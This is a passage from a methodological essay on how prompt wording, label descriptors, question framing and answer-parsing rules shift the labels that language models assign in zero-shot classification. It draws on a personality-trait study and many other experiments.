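The best evidence that the content of a description matters comes from toxicity detection. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, definitions borrowed from other datasets. Compared with the datasets' own definitions, two narrow definitions that covered only attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion, lowered the predicted positive rate by 7 and 12 points. Two broad definitions that covered rude or discouraging remarks in general raised it by 9 and 13 points.

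Length can't explain these results. One of the broad definitions is a single sentence, shorter than either narrow one, and it still raised the rate. The larger of the two falls came from a definition that explicitly excludes profanity and insults unless they target an identity group. This exclusion resembles a descriptor for "0", which suggests that the "0 only" condition would lower the rate. The comparison is loose, because Casanova and colleagues never applied a borrowed definition to the dataset it came from, so each average covers a slightly different set of texts. A narrow definition also changes what the label means, whereas adjectives for "0" are supposed to describe the other end of the same trait.

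Another experiment, in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), varied the balance between the two labels directly, but it used worked examples instead of descriptors, so it was not zero-shot. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. The prompt included four examples, each with a verdict of "yes" or "no", and the model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout.

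| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58% | 64% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two sets) | 55% and 56% | 62% and 66% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86% | 83% |
| *Human consensus* | *57%* | *64%* |

An excess of "yes" examples pushed the acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while an equal excess of "no" examples had almost no effect. If descriptors work the same way, a list weighted towards "1" could produce a large shift while a list weighted towards "0" produced none. The "0 only" row would then show no change, which none of the five simple explanations predicts. The evidence is thin, because Ahmad and colleagues used only one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example, the acceptance rate was again higher after a "yes"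 verdict than after a "no", by 5 points on one dataset and 7 on the other.

Two further studies cast doubt on the idea that small models apply descriptions literally. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in three sets of coding rules for political texts, so that each label had another label's definition. Mistral 7B's answers matched the shuffled definitions for only 3% to 13% of the texts and the labels' original meanings for 21% to 56%. Most of the remaining answers matched neither.

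Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, also swapped definitions between labels. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Swapping the definitions lowered Mistral 7B's average score only from 0.51 to 0.48, and Phi-3's from 0.24 to 0.23. Phi-3's score fell more on hate speech, from 0.20 to 0.06.

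These swaps are a harder test than the personality prompt because they give a label a definition that conflicts with its ordinary meaning, whereas the personality descriptors agreed with the trait's name. Still, if the content of a definition often has no effect on Mistral's labels, its 30-point shift on Neuroticism may come less from what the descriptors said than from the new question or the amount of text about the trait.

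### Does the cause matter in practice?

Di Cursi and colleagues could reply that their main claim is about enriched prompts as people actually write them. Someone who wants to improve a prompt about Openness will probably look up what open people are like and paste in the description. The prompt will then be one-sided, because definitions usually describe what something is rather than what it is not. The one-sentence definition of toxicity that Casanova and colleagues took from a widely used dataset is one-sided in this way. The warning about too many "present" labels applies to a researcher using such a prompt, whatever the cause.

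This is a fair defence of the practical finding, but it doesn't support the broader claim that descriptors themselves make a model more likely to answer "present". It also doesn't cover prompts that describe both labels with equal care, such as those in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. These include rules for "No" as well as "Yes", on the grounds that exclusion rules keep neighbouring cases out of the category.

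The cause also determines the remedy. If uneven cues caused the shift, the researcher could balance them, starting by restoring the 37 missing statements. Agreeableness would then be almost even, with 50 cues for "1" and 51 for "0", but Openness would still have 36 against 12, so the researcher would also have to trim one list or extend the other. If the new role and question caused the shift, balancing the lists would achieve little. The researcher would have to rewrite the question, or keep the prompt and correct the labels afterwards.

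## Why would wording move a model toward one label?

Whichever part of the enriched prompt caused the shift, it could have made a model more likely to answer "present" regardless of the text, or changed what the model counts as evidence in the text. Most of the direct evidence supports the first explanation, and the best-supported cause is an instruction that emphasizes one label.

### Evidence from the text plus a push from the prompt

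Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each label. The log-odds of "present" is the natural logarithm of the probability of "present" divided by the probability of "absent". It is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when "present" is more likely. The simplest account of a prompt effect adds two terms:

**log-odds of "present" = evidence from the text + push from the prompt**

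A prompt's push is the same for every text, while the evidence differs from text to text. In the invented example below, the minimal prompt has a push of 0 and two other prompts have pushes of 1 and 2. Each cell shows the probability of "present", in bold where the model would choose that label.

| Evidence from the text | Push of 0 | Push of 1 | Push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
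| −1.2 | 23% | 45% | **69%** |
| −0.3 | 43% | **67%** | **85%** |
| +0.5 | **62%** | **82%** | **92%** |
| +3.0 | **95%** | **98%** | **99%** |

A push of 1 flips only the text that was just short of even odds. A push of 2 also flips the next one, but neither push comes close to flipping the first text. In general, a positive push flips the texts whose evidence is negative but smaller in size than the push.

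The positive-rate shift therefore depends on how many texts lie in that band. If the evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero, a push of 1 flips 13% of the texts when the standard deviation is 3 and 48% when it is 0.5. A narrow spread may explain why the descriptors moved Llama's labels so much on Essays. Llama could barely distinguish the classes, and if most essays gave it only weak evidence either way, a small push would have been enough to flip many labels. Di Cursi and colleagues recorded only the final 0 or 1, so their results can't confirm this.

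Current models do show the pattern in the table. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models a set of moral dilemmas and asked about each in matched wordings, such as whether they approved or opposed a course of action. Separate rating scales measured each model's own stance. Changing the wording mattered most where a model was nearly undecided and hardly at all where it had a firm view. Huang describes this with the formula

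**probability of endorsing the action = σ((θ ± m) / s)**

where σ converts log-odds to a probability, θ is the model's stance, m is the push from the wording, and s sets how gradually the answers change from "no" to "yes". A model can look unaffected by wording because m is small, or only because few of the dilemmas are close calls for it.

A model is sometimes right to shift toward one label. If a prompt truthfully says that 80% of the texts are positive instead of 50%, Bayes' rule requires adding about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) to every text's log-odds of being positive. Laubrock tested such statements and found that base models, which have not been trained as assistants, shifted by less than this, while most of the assistant versions shifted by more.

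### When the prompt changes how the text is read

Descriptors can also change the evidence term. With "poetic" in the prompt, a model might start to count a metaphor as a sign of Openness, which would move essays with metaphors towards "present" and leave the others where they were. This improves the model's ranking of the essays if open students use more metaphors than others, but adds false positives if they don't.

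Where descriptors appear in a prompt limits how they can affect the label. Laubrock explains that a language model builds an internal state for each word or part of a word, and that this state can draw on earlier parts of the prompt but not later ones. Descriptors placed before an essay can therefore change how the model represents the essay, while those placed after it can only change how the model uses that representation to answer.

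The two effects are hard to distinguish using only a model's answers. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) is a study of models that take both images and text. When the researchers asked the same question once as "same?" and once as "different?", the models' direct answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time. In a version run on seven models, contradictions fell from 22.8% to 4.9% when each model first described the images without seeing the question, then answered from the descriptions alone. The question's wording may have been changing how the models interpreted the images. Or a written description may be stronger evidence than the image itself, so the same push toward one answer changed fewer answers.

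### A preference for certain label words

Huang cites two papers on this from 2021. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much a model favours each answer word when there is no content to judge, in order to correct for it. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman and colleagues studied how different words for the same answer compete for probability. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 40%, "yes" 30%, "present" 20% and "true" 10%. Comparing only "yes" with "no" gives a negative answer, although words that mean yes have 60% of the probability.

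A fixed bias toward "1" can't explain the shift in the personality study. Both prompts asked for the same two digits, so such a bias would have raised the log-odds of "1" equally under both. The enriched prompt must have strengthened the bias or shifted the labels in some other way.

Wording can change such a preference. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) showed this in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* by having five models play survey respondents and judge whether each of 213 news headlines was positive or negative.

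| How the model answered | Share of headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Arbitrary letters, K and L | 24.6% |
| Yes or no to "is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| Yes or no to "is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

Lu and colleagues then fitted a log-odds model with separate terms for the judgement and the word. It estimated a bias of 0.9 towards judging headlines negative and 1.3 towards the word "No". But the bias towards "No" depended on the question. Compared with the arbitrary letters, the question about negativity shifted answers towards "No" by about 2.5, while the question about positivity shifted them by less than 0.2, which could be chance. A bias towards the word alone would have shifted both equally. The models were also imitating people with assigned backgrounds, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary classification.

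### Do models have a habit of saying yes?

People tend to agree with the statements they are given in surveys, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. If language models had the same habit, asking them whether a trait is present would produce too many positive answers.

Daniel Braun tested this on legal texts in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* and concluded that, in English, models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. However, the published English counts suggest a different conclusion. Five models answered both "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" about the same statements, so a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time.

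| Model | "Yes" to "agree?" | "Yes" to "disagree?" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was nearly even. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option of a neutral question, such as "void" in "valid or void". That comparison works for the "agree" question, where "no" corresponds to the second option, but not for the "disagree" question, where "no" corresponds to the first. The models moved towards the second option under both questions, which looks more like a preference for one label than for one word. Part of that shift may come from the neutral question, which always listed the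 options in the same order.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, found leans in matching directions. They used 14 models to judge texts and asked each question in a positive and a negated form, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Llama models leaned towards "yes" by up to 2.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's models leaned towards "no" by up to 1.4.

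The contradictions were more common than those small averages suggest. Llama 3.1 8B gave incompatible answers to 24% of the pairs and GPT-5 to 6%. On toxicity, the task closest to ordinary text classification, the figures were 7% and 2%. The net lean is much smaller than the rate of contradiction, so many of the models must have answered "yes" twice to some texts and "no" twice to others.

Models lean differently on other tasks. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked factual questions in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other offering two written-out answers with the same meanings. Models tended to choose the negative answer more often in the yes-or-no format. This tendency was strongest on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, where it appeared in 86% of 28 combinations of model and dataset. That fits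 the log-odds account, because a push has the most influence where there is little evidence. On Chinese factual questions, by contrast, *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) reports that three models were over 77% accurate when the right answer was "yes" and under 65% accurate when it was "no". That could be a lean towards "yes", though the questions whose right answer was "no" may also have been harder.

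Reversing a question can separate a model's preference for a word from cautious judgement. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. They computed how strongly the facts favoured the tool and found the point on that scale at which each model switched to endorsing its use. If *t* is the model's real threshold and *b* is its preference for the word "No", the switch comes at *t* + *b* for the original question and *t* − *b* for the reversed one. Half the sum of the two measurements is therefore *t*, and half the difference is *b*.

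For four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for "No" accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. The other twelve were still reluctant to endorse the tool after Dong and colleagues removed that preference. A model's size does not determine its threshold, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small fell on opposite sides of the correct one.

Huang separated the causes further by independently varying the question, the printed order of the options and the labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible lean, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off leaned towards "no" by 0.91. Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 even when the answers were "A" and "B" and all the combinations were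 balanced. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22.

This last kind of lean most resembles a positive bias, because changing the label words doesn't remove it. But it was found in moral dilemmas, and not in every model. Because the direction of the lean varies across models and tasks, a general habit of saying "yes" is a poor explanation for a shift that appeared in all four small models in the personality study.

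### Putting one label in the foreground

A prompt can direct attention to one label without changing the labels or their definitions. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this most directly in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. Their first task was natural language inference, in which the second of two sentences either follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral").

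All the prompts defined the three labels the same way and differed only in one instruction. The baseline prompt asked the model to determine which relation held. The entailment prompt told it to focus on whether the first sentence gave enough support to make the second true. The contradiction prompt told it to look for information that made the second sentence false, and the uncertainty prompt asked whether the first sentence left the second undetermined.

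The table compares each of these three prompts with the baseline. Recall is for the label in the foreground, and the rate change is how much more or less often the model gave that label, in percentage points.

| Model | Label in the foreground | Recall | Rate change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Entailment | 0.916 → 0.994 | +23.8 | 47.6% → 37.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Contradiction | 0.289 → 0.446 | +13.4 | 47.6% → 45.8% |
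| SmolLM2 1.7B | Neutral | 0.222 → 0.527 | +26.6 | 47.6% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Entailment | 0.874 → 0.880 | +0.2 | 85.8% → 83.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Contradiction | 0.807 → 0.970 | +8.0 | 85.8% → 86.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Neutral | 0.892 → 0.970 | +16.2 | 85.8% → 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Entailment | 0.910 → 0.892 | −4.6 | 62.4% → 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Contradiction | 0.187 → 0.452 | +10.4 | 62.4% → 71.0% |
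| Mistral 7B | Neutral | 0.772 → 0.964 | +23.6 | 62.4% → 52.0% |

In seven of the nine comparisons, the model gave the foregrounded label at least eight percentage points more often. Some of these shifts were useful. Mistral missed over 80% of the contradictions with the baseline prompt, and the contradiction prompt raised its recall by 26.5 points. Since about a third of the pairs were contradictions, correct labels account for about 8.8 points of the 10.4-point rise in how often it chose that label. SmolLM2 chose entailment 23.8 points more often with the entailment prompt, but only 2.6 of those points came from pairs that were entailments.

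The one exception is that the entailment prompt slightly lowered Mistral's rate of "entailment" labels. Asking whether there is *enough* support may have raised the standard of proof, and Mistral did label more pairs neutral under this prompt. So emphasizing a label doesn't guarantee that a model will use it more often, especially if the instruction also implies a strict test.

In the second task, Kim and colleagues gave the models a claim and a fixed set of candidate evidence sentences. The models had to label the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient, and list the sentences they used. Mistral's use of evidence changed the most.

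| Mistral 7B | Baseline | Look for support | Look for refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, supported claims | 0.707 | 0.814 | 0.377 |
| Recall, refuted claims | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.299 |
| Recall, insufficient evidence | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.958 |
| Overlap with the correct evidence (F1) | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.522 |
| Share of chosen sentences that were irrelevant | 1.0% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

When told to look for refutation, Mistral answered "refutes" 13.4 points more often. It also chose irrelevant sentences more often and missed nearly half of the supported claims it had recognised before. The other two models changed less. Qwen, which was already 92% accurate, answered "refutes" 3.4 points more often, and SmolLM2 recognised no refuted claims under any prompt.

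This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that a prompt changed how a model interpreted the text, because the chosen evidence changed along with the label. But the answer format put the label before the evidence, so Mistral may have chosen sentences to fit a "refutes" label it had already given.

Research on social stereotypes has found a similar sensitivity to wording. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) defines framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. In one test, the model reads a short scenario that mentions people from two groups, then answers a question about it. The scenario never gives enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is always "unknown". A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and one that always picks the stereotyped answer scores 100.

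On questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.9 with positive wording and 13.1 with negative wording, a framing disparity of −12.2. Across this benchmark, bias was on average twice as large with negative wording. In a test of harmful replies to open-ended requests, however, all eight models did worse with positive wording. Lim and colleagues also had models consider the opposite wording and revise their first answer, which reduced the disparity on the stereotype questions by 92% on average. The wording of a question can therefore change which answer a model picks, but these results don't show a specific push towards "present", because the models chose between two groups and "unknown".

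### Long lists that fit almost anyone

A broad list of descriptors could raise the predicted positive rate because most texts match something on it. Suppose each of the 13 Openness statements in the enriched prompt has a 20% chance of fitting an essay by an open student and a 10% chance of fitting one by any other student, independently of the other statements. The predicted positive rate then depends heavily on how many statements must match before the model labels an essay open.

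| Matches needed for "present" | Open students labelled "present" | Other students labelled "present" | Predicted positive rate, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| At least three | 50% | 13% | 32% |

The same list can therefore produce far too many positive labels or too few. This mechanism works through the evidence term, since each text gains according to what it contains. But if nearly every text matches a few items, they all gain about the same amount, and the effect will look like a constant push. This explanation rests only on arithmetic. The experiments above don't directly support it, because none of them varied the breadth of a list.

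### Which causes fit the personality result?

Foregrounding is the best candidate explanation. Direct evidence for it comes from a Mistral 7B model, it can work without changing the label words, and the enriched prompt's uneven lists emphasized "present" more than "absent". It can also explain the size of the shift, because a one-sentence instruction moved some models' label rates by more than 20 points. But the instructions in that experiment were not descriptors, and they came with definitions of all three labels.

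The models' answer probabilities would help distinguish these causes. If the descriptors only made the model favour "present" in general, the log-odds of that label would rise by about the same amount for every essay. If broad matching were responsible, the rise would be larger for essays that fit more of the listed statements. If the descriptors helped the model recognise a trait, the rise would be larger for students who have it. The open models in the personality study can provide these probabilities, so researchers could test this on the original texts.

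## Do richer prompts give more usable answers, and what do discarded answers hide?

In the personality study, the enriched prompt made far more of Phi-3's answers usable. Phi-3 labelled all 2,467 essays with the enriched prompt but only 374 to 489 with the minimal one, depending on the trait. Di Cursi and colleagues dropped the unusable answers before calculating any scores, so Phi-3's results for the two prompts describe different sets of essays. For three of the five traits, the remaining answers are not enough to tell whether the enriched prompt raised or lowered Phi-3's predicted positive rate.

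### Reading a label from an answer

There are four common ways to turn a model's output into a label, including the two that Pecher and colleagues compared.

| Method | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First character | Accepts an answer that begins with an allowed label, such as 0 or 1 | Rejects "The answer is 1" but accepts "1 or 0, depending on the context" |
| String matching | Searches the whole answer for exactly one allowed label | Rejects answers that mention two labels, and may read "not toxic" as "toxic" |
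| Token probabilities | Ignores the reply and compares the probabilities of the label words | Gives a label even when all those probabilities are tiny |
| Forced format | Blocks every word that could not lead to an allowed label | Gives a label even when the model would have refused |

Di Cursi and colleagues used the first method and cut off each answer after 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They note that Phi-3 sometimes put the right label inside a longer sentence, which their rule rejects. They stored these wordy answers for later study, so we don't know how many would have been usable under a more lenient rule.

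Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how a model's answer is read. Pecher and colleagues gave the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B film reviews followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "Overall, my feedback to the film is". Comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" gave an accuracy of 85%, but searching the generated text for those words gave only 14%, because the model rarely wrote the correct label even when it had assigned it the higher probability.

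### Why answers fail

Di Cursi and colleagues read a sample of the invalid answers. GPT-4's came from its safety filters. Phi-3's were misunderstandings, long-winded replies, and refusals on the grounds that it lacked context.

Phi-3 mostly failed on the same essays whatever the trait. Each trait had between 1,978 and 2,093 failures, and only 2,146 essays had a failure on any trait. The cause is therefore probably something about the essays rather than the traits, possibly their length. The median text has 726 words in Essays, about 318 in MyPersonality and 25 in Pandora, and Phi-3's failure rates with the minimal prompt fall in the same order, from over 80% to about 10% to about 3%. But the three datasets also differ in many other ways.

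In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo assign 900 texts about elections to six categories of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. The model classified each text six times with each prompt. They counted a text as a failure if none of the six answers had the required form, a category followed by an explanation. They sorted failures into seven types, from missing responses to contradictory explanations.

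| Prompt | Failures | Of which formatting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions, no examples | 13 (1.4%) | 0 |
| The same, plus two examples per category | 476 (52.9%) | 337 |
| Formal definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 (4.9%) | 0 |

Some of the answers counted as formatting errors contained a usable label. "Classification: Conspiracy", for example, counted as a failure because of the extra word at the start. Other failures occurred because the list of categories had no option for a text without manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo answered "None" to a text praising Tennessee's record on innovation, which also counted as a failure, though it may have been the best answer available.

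The same 13 texts got no response with any of the three prompts. Madhavan and colleagues explain that such texts typically trigger safety filters or exceed the model's capabilities, and give the example of an inflammatory post about street violence. If filters tend to block the most extreme texts, discarding the unanswered ones will make a collection look milder than it is.

### Most of the gain came from one model

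The table shows the share of invalid answers in the personality study, first for the minimal prompt and then for the enriched one. Each range covers the five traits.

| Model | Essays | MyPersonality | Pandora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 80–85% → 0% | 10–11% → 0% | 2.4–3.4% → under 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.3% → about 0.1% | 1.2% → 0% | 0.3–0.5% → 1.5–2.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | under 0.1% → under 0.1% |
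| Gemma 7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.5–0.8% → 0% |
| GPT-4 (minimal only) | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

For every open model except Phi-3, at most 1.2% of answers to the minimal prompt were invalid, so the enriched prompt could add few usable answers. On Pandora, Llama's invalid answers became several times more common with the enriched prompt, though they remained rare.

These figures also leave out three other models, Zephyr, Falcon and Minerva, which Di Cursi and colleagues excluded because the models consistently failed to give a valid 0 or 1. The study therefore can't show whether descriptors would help the models that were worst at giving valid answers.

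It is also unclear whether the descriptors caused Phi-3's improvement. The minimal prompt told the models to answer with a single digit and no explanation. The enriched prompt had no such rule, but it ended with two lists, each headed by the output it called for, "1" or "0". Those reminders of the output format may have helped Phi-3 more than the adjectives did.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

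With the minimal prompt, Phi-3 gave 374 valid answers for Agreeableness, covering 190 agreeable students and 184 others. Positive recall was 0.83 and negative recall was 0.20, so it labelled about 305 of these students, or 82%, "present". With the enriched prompt, the recalls were 0.58 and 0.50 on all 2,467 essays, so it labelled 54% "present".

This looks like a fall of 27 points. But we don't know what Phi-3 would have answered for the other 2,093 essays. If every missing label were "absent", the minimal prompt's rate would be 305 out of 2,467, or 12%. If every one were "present", it would be 97%. In general, if a share *v* of the answers is valid and a share *r* of those say "present", then

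***v* × *r* ≤ rate for all texts ≤ *v* × *r* + (1 − *v*)**

The width of this range equals the share of invalid answers. Here is the same calculation for each trait.

| Trait | Valid answers, minimal prompt | Rate among valid answers | Possible rate for all essays | Rate with enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 465 | 85% | 16–97% | 98% |
| Conscientiousness | 399 | 80% | 13–97% | 43% |
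| Extraversion | 489 | 77% | 15–95% | 84% |
| Agreeableness | 374 | 82% | 12–97% | 54% |
| Neuroticism | 398 | 93% | 15–99% | 99% |

For Openness and Neuroticism, the enriched prompt's rate is about equal to the highest rate possible with the minimal prompt, so enriching the prompt almost certainly didn't lower it. For the other three traits, the rate could have risen or fallen.

This matters most for Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, where Phi-3 appears to contradict the general pattern by labelling fewer students "present" with the enriched prompt. The apparent fall is real if Phi-3 would have labelled more than about 49% of the missing essays "present" for Agreeableness, or more than about 35% for Conscientiousness. Since Phi-3 answered "present" for about four in five of the essays it did label, a fall seems more likely than a rise. But the essays it failed to label may not resemble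 the ones it labelled.

The range is deliberately pessimistic because it covers every possibility, including implausible ones, but it is narrow when failures are rare. With the enriched prompt, Llama left 220 of Pandora's 14,221 texts without an Openness label, so its rate for all the texts must lie between 59% and 61%.

Many studies choose one way of handling the failures instead of reporting a range, and for Phi-3 this choice determines the result. The rows below show different ways of treating the 2,093 missing Agreeableness labels.

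| Treatment of invalid answers | Predicted positive rate | Accuracy | Apparent shift with the enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 82% | 52% | −27 points |
| Count them as "absent" | 12% | 47% | +42 points |
| Count them as "present" | 97% | 53% | −43 points |
| Give each text the wrong label | 52% | 8% | +2 points |

Di Cursi and colleagues discarded unreadable answers. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, counted them as wrong, spreading them as evenly as possible over the incorrect labels when calculating macro-F1. With only two labels, each unreadable answer gets the one incorrect label, as in the last row. Counting failures as wrong makes sense when testing how useful a system is, because a missing label is useless. But it makes the predicted positive rate meaningless, since that rate then depends on the true labels of texts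 the model never labelled.

A fairer comparison would use only the essays that received a valid answer with both prompts. For Agreeableness, these are the 374 that Phi-3 labelled with the minimal prompt, since it labelled every essay with the enriched one. Di Cursi and colleagues could make this comparison without running the models again if they kept each essay's label. It would show how the prompt changed Phi-3's labels on those essays, but not on the ones it failed to label.

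### Definitions can also make answers less usable

Older models often did worse with more detailed prompts. In the largest experiment on this, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B, all available in mid-2023 (*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*).

Their prompts varied in four respects: whether they defined the labels, whether they asked for a label or a numerical score for each label, whether they asked for an explanation, and whether the wording was full or concise. Combining these options gives 16 prompts. The tasks were to judge whether comments were toxic, how positive film reviews were, how one tweet responded to a rumour in another, and how news headlines framed their subject. The film review task had only eight prompts because it had no label definitions.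 Altogether the models produced 362,928 annotations.

The table shows the share of valid answers without and then with definitions, averaged over the other variations.

| Task | Falcon 7B | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 labels) | 88% → 88% | 99.6% → 99.7% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| Response to a rumour (4 labels) | 46% → 43% | 91% → 81% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| News frames (9 labels) | 65% → 38% | 40% → 0.7% | 90% → 99% |

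With two labels, the case closest to the personality study, adding definitions made no real difference to the validity of the answers. With nine labels, definitions increased validity for ChatGPT but sharply reduced it for the other two models. Atreja and colleagues suggest that several definitions make the instructions harder to follow. PaLM 2 also often refused the news task.

PaLM 2's results on the news task show how misleading it can be to discard invalid answers. With definitions in the prompt, the number of correct labels fell from about 2,600 to fewer than 60. Accuracy on valid answers still rose from 62% to 76%, but the 76% figure is based on only about 76 valid answers out of 10,408.

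Asking for an explanation changed the labels themselves. ChatGPT called 20% of the film reviews neutral without an explanation and 54% with one, when the true share was about 18%. All four of the other labels became less common, and accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Invalid answers can't account for this, because they made up less than 2% of ChatGPT's answers in either condition. Asking Falcon to explain its toxicity labels raised the share of valid comments it marked toxic from 78% to 92%, although only 17% of the comments were toxic.

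On film reviews, the explanations raised the validity of PaLM 2's answers from 78% to 92% but did not improve ChatGPT's, which was already almost perfect. So a request that helps one model give readable answers may only distort another model's labels. All three models are long out of date, and newer ones may not fail in the same ways.

### What happens when a prompt gives no instructions

Pecher and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity researchers have reported comes from prompts that never state the task. They compared ten prompts that lacked instructions with ten that included them, using film reviews, news topics and multiple-choice questions. They tested the base and assistant versions of three Llama releases.

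Without instructions, the models put hardly any probability on the labels. For film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6% and "positive" 1.9%, leaving over 97% for other words. With instructions, these averages rose to 23% and 30%. Accuracy, measured from these probabilities, rose from 69% to 85%.

Adding instructions to the prompt made the answers more usable and also weakened Llama's preference for "positive". About half the reviews are positive, but Llama's average probability for "positive" was three times that for "negative" without instructions and 1.3 times with them.

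Instructions did not always help. When Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities, the base models were less accurate on news topics with instructions than without them. Adding two worked examples per label helped most consistently, though the prompt is then no longer zero-shot.

To find out where the failure arises, Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at each layer, or stage of processing. Classifiers trained on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. The information needed for the label was mostly present in those layers, and the failure arose in the last layers, where the model turns that information into words.

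This helps explain why Llama, Mistral and Gemma did so well with the personality study's minimal prompt. That prompt names the trait and both labels, so Pecher and colleagues would class it as an instruction prompt. The type of prompt doesn't explain why Phi-3 failed to follow the same instructions on most of the essays.

### Forcing a valid answer

A researcher can get valid answers without descriptors by forcing the model to answer in a fixed format. At each step, this sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and scales up the rest. If the only allowed outputs are "0" and "1", every text gets a label. Di Cursi and colleagues report that they did not do this because Ollama, the program they used to run the open models, could not restrict answers to particular tokens.

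With single-digit labels, forcing the model to answer with one of them doesn't change their relative probabilities. Suppose Phi-3 is about to write "The text" and gives "1" a probability of 1.2% and "0" a probability of 0.8%. Forcing scales these up to 60% and 40%, which keeps the ratio at three to two. *AdapTrack* defines an undistorted constraint as one that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed answers.

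Longer labels can break it. In this invented example, the allowed labels are "present" and "not present".

| | "present" | "not present" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | 30% | 50% |
| Probability of "present" after "not" | n/a | 20% |
| Probability of the whole label | 30% | 10% |
| Probability with forced format | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Without a forced format, the model is three times as likely to write "present" as "not present", because it would usually follow "not" with another word, such as "clear". The forced format removes those continuations only after the model has written "not", so the model gives the less likely label. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that forcing divides each label's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, so labels reached through steps where the allowed tokens are unlikely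 get the largest boost. *AdapTrack* (2025) documents large distortions of this kind and proposes a method for avoiding them.

Using digits as labels can lower accuracy. Cook and Song tested 11 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five classification datasets. Replacing the full labels with single-token codes, such as letters, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Otherwise, the choice between free and forced answers rarely made a significant difference to accuracy. However, accuracy and macro-F1 can stay the same while labels shift, as the invented prompts A and B showed.

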